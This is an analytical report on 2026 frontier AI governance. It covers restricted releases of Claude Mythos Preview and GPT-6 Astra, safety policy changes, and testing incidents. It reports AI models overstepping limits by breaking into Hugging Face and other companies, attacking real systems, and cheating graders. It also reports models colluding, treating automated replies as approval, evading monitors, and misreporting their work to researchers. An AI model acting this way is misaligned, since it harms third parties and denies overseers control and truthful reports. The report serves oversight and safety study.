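Anthropic writes the policy, judges whether it has complied and can change the text. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, objected in May 2025 that such plans are voluntary. The timing of one revision supports the complaint. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, including any employee who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic called this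 a minor revision, but these are the employees best placed to steal the weights.

The policy has had nine versions since September 2023. The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. Before that, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

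Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, addresses part of the objection. Anthropic now commits to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections it adopted provisionally for Opus 4, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, and to publishing any changes. The policy also calls for regular risk reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

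For the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses. Its recommendation to the industry is stricter and would probably require security that can stop well-funded attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level by itself, and it can still change the policy without anyone else's permission.

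## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: restricted access and added safeguards

Anthropic let anyone use Claude Opus 4 but filtered what it would help with. In April 2026, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to use for securing software, because the model was so good at hacking. Five months later, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It sold the model to the public but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group.

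Both companies used *staged release*, in which a provider first gives a few people access to a model, then widens access as it learns more about the model. OpenAI had set the precedent in 2019, when it released successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months because it feared misuse.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding *vulnerabilities* (software flaws that an attacker could use) and writing *exploits* (working ways to use them). The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to TechInformed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, independently confirmed part of this. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it reported continued improvement on short hacking puzzles and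 a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared such a model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, including some who might be less careful. It therefore set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use it to find flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the work and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

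Anthropic's policy had no threshold that required this decision, because the company had dropped its cyber category in February. Anthropic could therefore act on evidence that no written rule covered, but outsiders had no standard for judging either the restriction or when Anthropic relaxed it.

On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it extended the project to roughly 150 more organisations. A week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

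Sending a request elsewhere is gentler than refusing it, because a customer whose harmless question sets off the filter still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The provider can therefore accept more false alarms, but Anthropic accepted too many with its first biology filters for Fable 5. The method also works only on requests that the filters recognise as dangerous. For nine weeks, the April restriction had kept the public away from every ability of Mythos Preview, including any that nobody had thought to filter, and Fable 5 did not have that protection.

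### Was the rise in ability real?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests, and its launch had caused no catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached one conclusion about finding vulnerabilities and another about exploiting them.

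For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the gap between the two models is uncertain, but Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend even at the low end of its interval.

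The review also explains why the models had looked equal. Some people had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic never gave to its partners. Others had relied on tests in which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a difference between them.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much weaker, because researchers had no comparable test with room for improvement. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Spending on the search rose at the same time, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

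Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a useful comparison because its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This result probably understates what the model can do for ordinary software, because few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl. By contrast, the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that the newest models had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks, but it was a Glasswing partner and did not compare the models with older ones on an equal budget.

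Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this part of the work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check and repair the code. It can raise fewer false alarms partly because it can write an exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

This makes the case for restricting the model somewhat stronger than the case for giving defenders a head start. Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits, the ability Anthropic had most reason to keep from attackers. Defenders mainly needed to find flaws, and they could have done much of that with models already on sale if somebody had paid for the work.

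### How GPT-6 Astra met a threshold set in advance

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had written down the relevant capability level beforehand. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

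On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might qualify, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI then began disclosing them to the software's maintainers. In separate sessions led by experts, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

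Outside testers also found a large rise. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI later tried both models on its hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview completed and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. These results make it hard to argue that OpenAI exaggerated the rise.

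The threshold also applied before release. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after other models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and it held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. OpenAI also placed unusually extensive controls on internal use. It encrypted the saved versions of the model and monitored every use that involved tools, with staff on call to stop a task. New versions had to pass alignment tests before anyone could use them internally, and their use was restricted at first.

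### The safeguards and the terms of release

OpenAI wanted to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against the model carrying out attacks without permission. To address the first risk, it trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, expanded its classifiers and placed stricter limits on accounts that appeared risky. In cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

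An attacker can try more than once, however. If ten attempts were independent and each had a 91.5% chance of refusal, the chance that at least one would get through is about 59%. The classifiers might still stop the answer, and repeated attempts might draw attention to the account. But a provider should not rely too heavily on those layers, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended AI systems.

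To address the second danger, OpenAI added a monitor to every public use of Astra that involves tools. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and its actions, and stop a task that appears unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then be asked to review the action, while a task running in another company's software ends. Such a monitor could stop a file agent from making a locked folder public even if no test had included that failure, provided it classified the change as one the customer had not allowed.

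OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitor at launch. *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Nobody has shown that it does this without instructions, but the result means that a main safeguard became less reliable as the model became more dangerous.

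OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt users more often than it ultimately wanted, including during long tasks unrelated to security.

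| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the restriction | Anthropic's own judgement | A threshold OpenAI had set in advance |
| What the public could not use | The whole model | The most advanced hacking abilities |
| First users | About 50 organisations securing software | Daybreak Access organisations, then paying customers |
| Main protection against unforeseen harm | The small number of users | A monitor for unauthorised actions |
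| Main cost | Everyone else had to wait | Interruptions to legitimate work |

Anthropic's approach requires less knowledge of what might go wrong. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit from the model, but it depends on software that can distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra before its public release but published its own report on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether it attacked anything outside the task. Other language models simulated the whole setting, so Astra could not reach a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it.

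In UK AISI simulations, Astra carried out a full *supply-chain attack*, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. The model wrote malicious code and used fake identities to get it accepted into simulated open-source projects unrelated to its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

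These results seem to contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date and found it much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. One of OpenAI's tests gave models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

The difference may lie in how clearly the testers stated the limits. OpenAI emphasised that Astra respected explicit restrictions. When AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra may follow stated rules better than its predecessor but go further than it did when nobody has stated one. That would be a serious weakness when the risks are unknown, because a provider can't write a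 specific rule against an action it hasn't imagined. A general rule such as AISI's helps a great deal, but it still failed in 8% of those runs.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this message as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. The provider of a file agent could cause the same problem by letting a program answer approval prompts when a customer is away.

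The 29.2% figure does not predict how often Astra will attack somebody in ordinary use, because customers rarely set it a hacking exercise and they use it with the safeguards on. AISI also acknowledges that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation, which could explain some of the attacks.

OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks is closer to everyday work. Socket, a software security company, notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra received 34 of the more serious warnings in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. In one case the model read workplace messages using a credential it had extracted, and in another it changed a script to get past a safeguard. Warnings about searching for credentials were more common for Astra than for its predecessor, though Astra received fewer warnings in total.

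### What staged access does about unknown risks

Restricting access gives the provider time to react to an unforeseen fault. As an invented example, suppose a model does something disastrous once in ten million requests. If 200 organisations each send it 5,000 requests a day, the disaster happens about once every ten days, and the provider can investigate before the next one. If the public sends it 100 million requests a day, the disaster happens about ten times a day.

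But with fewer requests, the provider also learns more slowly. In a three-week trial with those 200 organisations, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that the disaster never happened. The provider might then open the model to everyone with added confidence that the trial did not justify.

Early access also gives defenders time, which is especially useful in cybersecurity because they can repair a flaw without predicting the attack. Once they repair it, attackers can't use it, whichever model they have. The 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing are therefore evidence of a benefit, but that count doesn't show how many the partners repaired before Fable 5 came out. Many other harms have no comparable flaw for defenders to repair. For example, a few months' warning would not have protected people from GPT-4o's flattery unless OpenAI had used the time to look for it.

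A third benefit is evidence from real work. Glasswing partners could tell Anthropic how often the model raised false alarms in their own code, which no benchmark would have measured as well. OpenAI based its public monitoring system on its internal one and says its internal experience with Astra shaped the safeguards it launched. A provider can learn this way about faults it never thought to test for, as long as its first users encounter and report them.

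### Selected users, rivals and the provider's choice

The first users may never run into those faults, because providers choose them for their differences from the public. An engineer who checks a bank's own code has the bank's permission, understands the output and has no reason to try to break the safeguards. The engineer is also unlikely to ask the model whether to stop taking medication. A provider would therefore learn little from a year of successful use by security teams about how the model responds to a lonely teenager or what a persistent criminal could get it to do.

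A provider can partly correct for this by adding different kinds of users at each stage. OpenAI's second group, its paying customers, is much more varied than Anthropic's list of organisations. But a release to that many customers is no longer small, so the provider learns the most at the stage when the most people are exposed.

Rivals also limit how long the head start lasts. Within a month of the Glasswing announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.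 The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, a similar model could become available to download between August and November 2026, and Anthropic's access rules would not cover it. The gap might be longer for a model so far ahead of the trend. Either way, Anthropic could only delay attackers' access to such abilities, not prevent it, so the value of the restriction depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

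Finally, the provider decides who benefits. Glasswing included maintainers of critical software as well as large technology companies, and it expanded in June, so IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* is a little harsh when it says the programme limited Mythos to "a few major technology companies". Large technology companies are a sensible place to start, because a fix to a widely used operating system or browser protects everyone who installs it.

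Still, these companies already had some of the best security teams in the world, and they gained early use of a model their smaller competitors could not buy. OpenAI's restrictions have a similar effect. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the company acknowledged the restrictions would also prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work to secure their systems. For example, fixing another company's browser does not fix the booking software a hospital wrote for itself. The hospital has to find the flaws in that software, with whatever model it is allowed to use, before attackers get a better model.

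## The 2026 testing incidents: harm before release

A model can cause harm while its provider is still testing it, and restricting access to the finished model does not prevent this. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Providers run hacking tests to learn what a model can do, and they usually switch off some safeguards first so that the model doesn't refuse to attack. In such a test, a capable model is trying to carry out an attack, and its isolation from the outside world may be the only protection left.

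### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release.

OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model must exploit a given piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and did not run the classifiers it uses for customers.

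The models left the test environment and searched for answers elsewhere. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also got into four accounts on other services. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* adds that they gained the ability to change Hugging Face's private source code, although the company found no sign that they altered any public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the campaign involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

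In July, OpenAI said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Its fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called their behaviour misaligned. The models cheated to get a better score, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

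Some agents refused to take part. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but carried on after another agent posted "GO". The break-in did not raise their scores. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. It published them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The first search missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic disclosed it in September.

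All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, the security company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra. Each exercise had a fictional story and a hidden piece of information to find. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic did not tell the models which systems they were allowed to attack.

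| Model | What it did to real systems | How it responded to signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that it was still in a simulation |
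| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Tried to abandon the task first but had no way to do so |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they found was simulated.

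Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in September, after rerunning the models from various points in the records. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that the internet was real, it acknowledged more possible harm but usually kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring, because the model continued in most of the reruns.

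Anthropic now blames two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It had published the first account a week after starting its review. Quick disclosure was useful to other companies, but readers should expect such early accounts to change.

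Meta and Google also confirmed incidents. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### Faulty test environments or misbehaving models?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were mainly failures of containment and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. This is a good explanation of how Anthropic's models reached the internet. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and checking the connections before each exercise would probably have revealed the error.

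Configuration explains less of the OpenAI incident, because OpenAI had built and tested an isolated environment and its models still got out. But the company had not applied protections that it used elsewhere. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not run on these tests. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, giving the model the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses made it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

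However, a gap in the isolation does not cause a model to attack anyone. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain how it got online.

Anthropic's reruns also suggest that different models need different remedies. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, so clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm. Clues that the target was real made little difference to Mythos 5. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the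 setting was simulated, so their rate in a real setting is uncertain.

Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic was seeking publicity. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure reflected real worry or was marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was competing with OpenAI over break-ins. Anthropic's September account is hard to read as an advertisement because it replaced a flattering explanation with a damaging one, though a company may benefit from a reputation for powerful models.

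Constellation Research also points out that neither company's incidents would have happened without prompting. The testers had indeed asked for attacks, but OpenAI's testers had specified which software to attack, and one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

### What a risk assessment could have foreseen

OpenAI had direct warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, about six weeks earlier, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who dealt with it did not realise how significant the messages were, and they had the affected system repaired and the tests restarted. Axios reported the missed signs in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that some of them should have led to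 an earlier response.

OpenAI also knew that its models could behave this way. In the week of its first disclosure, it described an earlier model that had learned to work around an approval system during long tasks. The company had paused that model's internal use and rebuilt the monitoring. As with GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI had not applied what it knew about this type of fault where the next failure occurred.

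Anthropic had reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, but its tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

A risk assessment could have identified these dangers without predicting the details. A team using system-theoretic process analysis would ask what happens if no one sends the command to stop a model when it is needed, and would find that nothing was monitoring OpenAI's tests closely enough to trigger that command. The team could also ask what a model would do if its isolation failed, without knowing how it might fail. The file agent's testers could ask the same question about their practice folders. If a practice folder were linked to a customer's live storage by mistake, a routine trial would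 delete real files.

The cooperation between agents was harder to foresee, because OpenAI had given them separate tasks and no means of communicating. OpenAI believes the behaviour carried over from other training, in which agents were supposed to work together. A monitor that looked for unauthorised actions could have caught it even if nobody had predicted it.

Both companies had treated tests as a way to measure risk and paid less attention to the risk the tests created. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and major training runs, which it considered more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its hacking tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

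Anthropic paused its partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and wrote rules for restarting them. Under these rules, testers should check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable and monitor the model as it works. They should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions of the environment, which may be wrong. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked far less often when told its limits plainly, which supports the advice on stating limits.

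Monitoring can also miss problems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real goals. For example, when Anthropic ran new monitors on the old records, it found that those that review records after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Its monitors for blocking actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

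### The pauses in OpenAI's training

During its two-week pause after the July incident, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its research. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

On 20 September, a research model in training reached the internet again and used a public chatbot. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and reviewers responded three minutes later, but they took two and a half hours to end the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which may explain the delay.

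In August, OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for staff to pause any activity that triggered a severe alert they could not dismiss. The September run lasted five times as long. OpenAI considered this incident less serious than the earlier ones, so the limit may not have applied, but the delay shows that quick detection has limited use if staff can't stop the model.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September, along with cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Within hours it paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

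On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models. It had tightened security and barred internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. If that is right, the public learned of the restart about three weeks after it happened.

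In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had itself paused the riskier parts of training its unreleased models for several weeks.

### Safety cases before training continues

Safety cases have usually supported a decision to release or use a system. On 28 September, three days after disclosing the second escape, OpenAI proposed extending them to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

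For the file agent, the provider might have to show that its practice folders contain no real customer files, that a monitor covers every run, and that staff have recently tested the means of stopping a run, which would have been useful in September. The provider would also have to explain any earlier misbehaviour before training the agent further. That requirement might have led OpenAI's managers to look more closely at what happened in May.

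OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new and complex behaviour. A convincing argument about one model may not hold for its successor a month later. The company also writes the documentation and decides whether it is good enough, unless it lets an outsider make that decision.

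On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures for three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

The research measures respond directly to the incidents. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In September the alert alone took up to 15 minutes, so the automatic stop may be more valuable, provided the monitoring detects the connection.

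### Evaluators inside the company

The public knows about these incidents mostly from the companies that caused them. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate its models' behaviour, and they published their own report alongside OpenAI's August account. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR covering all four of its incidents. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

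*Embedded assessments* would make such access routine. Independent evaluators would be able to use a company's internal systems, talk to its staff and read its documents, much as an employee can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) on 21 September, argues that outside evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Such tests reveal little about risks that depend on how a company uses and supervises a model internally. Evaluators who tested only the model at OpenAI in May could not have discovered that nobody was monitoring the hacking tests.

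GovAI identifies seven questions that a company and its evaluators need to settle. The July incident provides examples of why each matters.

| Design question | An example from tests like OpenAI's |
|---|---|
| Scope | Do the evaluators examine the test environments as well as the models? |
| Information gathering | Can they read the agents' messages and question staff who saw them? |
| Duration | Do they stay for a few weeks or permanently? |
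| Timing | Do they begin before training or shortly before release? |
| Terms of engagement | Can the company end the work because it dislikes a finding? |
| Disclosure | What may they publish, and how soon? |
| Escalation | Whom can they tell if managers ignore a warning? |

GovAI recommends that developers start continuous assessments now, covering at least how they monitor internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. It also recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Continuous access matters because an annual inspection could easily have missed the roughly two months in which OpenAI's models went from their first unauthorised message to breaking into Hugging Face.

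The chief executives of leading AI companies have committed to hosting embedded assessments. OpenAI began a pilot on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives similar access but concerns particular incidents. Embedded assessments go further than the outside testing that the EU Code requires before release, but companies can choose whether to host them.

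That choice is one reason to doubt the evaluators' independence. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported many questions about their independence and the state of their science. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to publish something that could end the relationship, even if nobody pressures it. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and delays before publication. These rules should help, although a delay that gives the company time to fix a security flaw also postpones bad news.

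In September, Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Less than two months later, OpenAI named Transluce as one of the four assessors. Choosing an organisation that had just embarrassed it counts in OpenAI's favour, but Transluce made that finding from outside, without needing the company's permission to investigate or publish.

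Outside evaluators can also introduce risks, since Anthropic's four incidents all happened in environments a partner had built. GovAI argues that embedded assessments allow stronger security controls because the evaluators work within the developer's systems. An unreleased model would then run in fewer places, but the evaluators would depend on the same internal protections they had come to check.

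## GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delayed model: the decision not to release

After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the finished model behaved in tests. Anthropic postponed training its next model, so it had nothing to test yet. Withholding a model protects the public even from faults nobody has thought of, but only until the company releases that model or a successor with the same faults. It does not prevent harm from tests or internal use.

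### Two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but dropped the plan on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the new model promised a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, but that in internal testing it failed to follow instructions, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The New York Times also reported that the model did not meet safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

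OpenAI had found two *regressions*, or ways in which a new model is worse than its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra did things the user had not authorised, and it misreported what it had done. The combination is worse than either fault alone. Suppose the file agent empties the thirty-day store without permission. A customer who is told can complain, and the provider can investigate. But if the agent reports that it removed only some duplicates, the customer may not discover the loss until months later. Both faults also matter more in a model built to work alone, because its report may be all the user sees.

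To find a regression, a company needs comparable results for the older model, and OpenAI had recent ones. On 22 September, six days before the cancellation, OpenAI (2026) noted in GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and added the model's results on the new versions. But the press reports describe GPT-6.1 Astra's faults without giving figures, so outsiders can't tell whether it misreported its work slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra or ten times as often.

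Small regressions are hard to detect. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew a serious warning about once in 1,600 tasks. A successor twice as bad would average two warnings in 1,600 tasks instead of one, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI therefore probably saw a large change, ran a great many tasks, or used tests that provoke such behaviour much more often than ordinary work.

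OpenAI seems to have relied on judgement, rather than a set limit, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The threshold that GPT-6 Astra had crossed in OpenAI's safety framework concerned hacking ability, not honesty or obedience. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and unreliability, the grounds for this cancellation, as possible reasons to block a launch, but it did not say how much of either it would tolerate.

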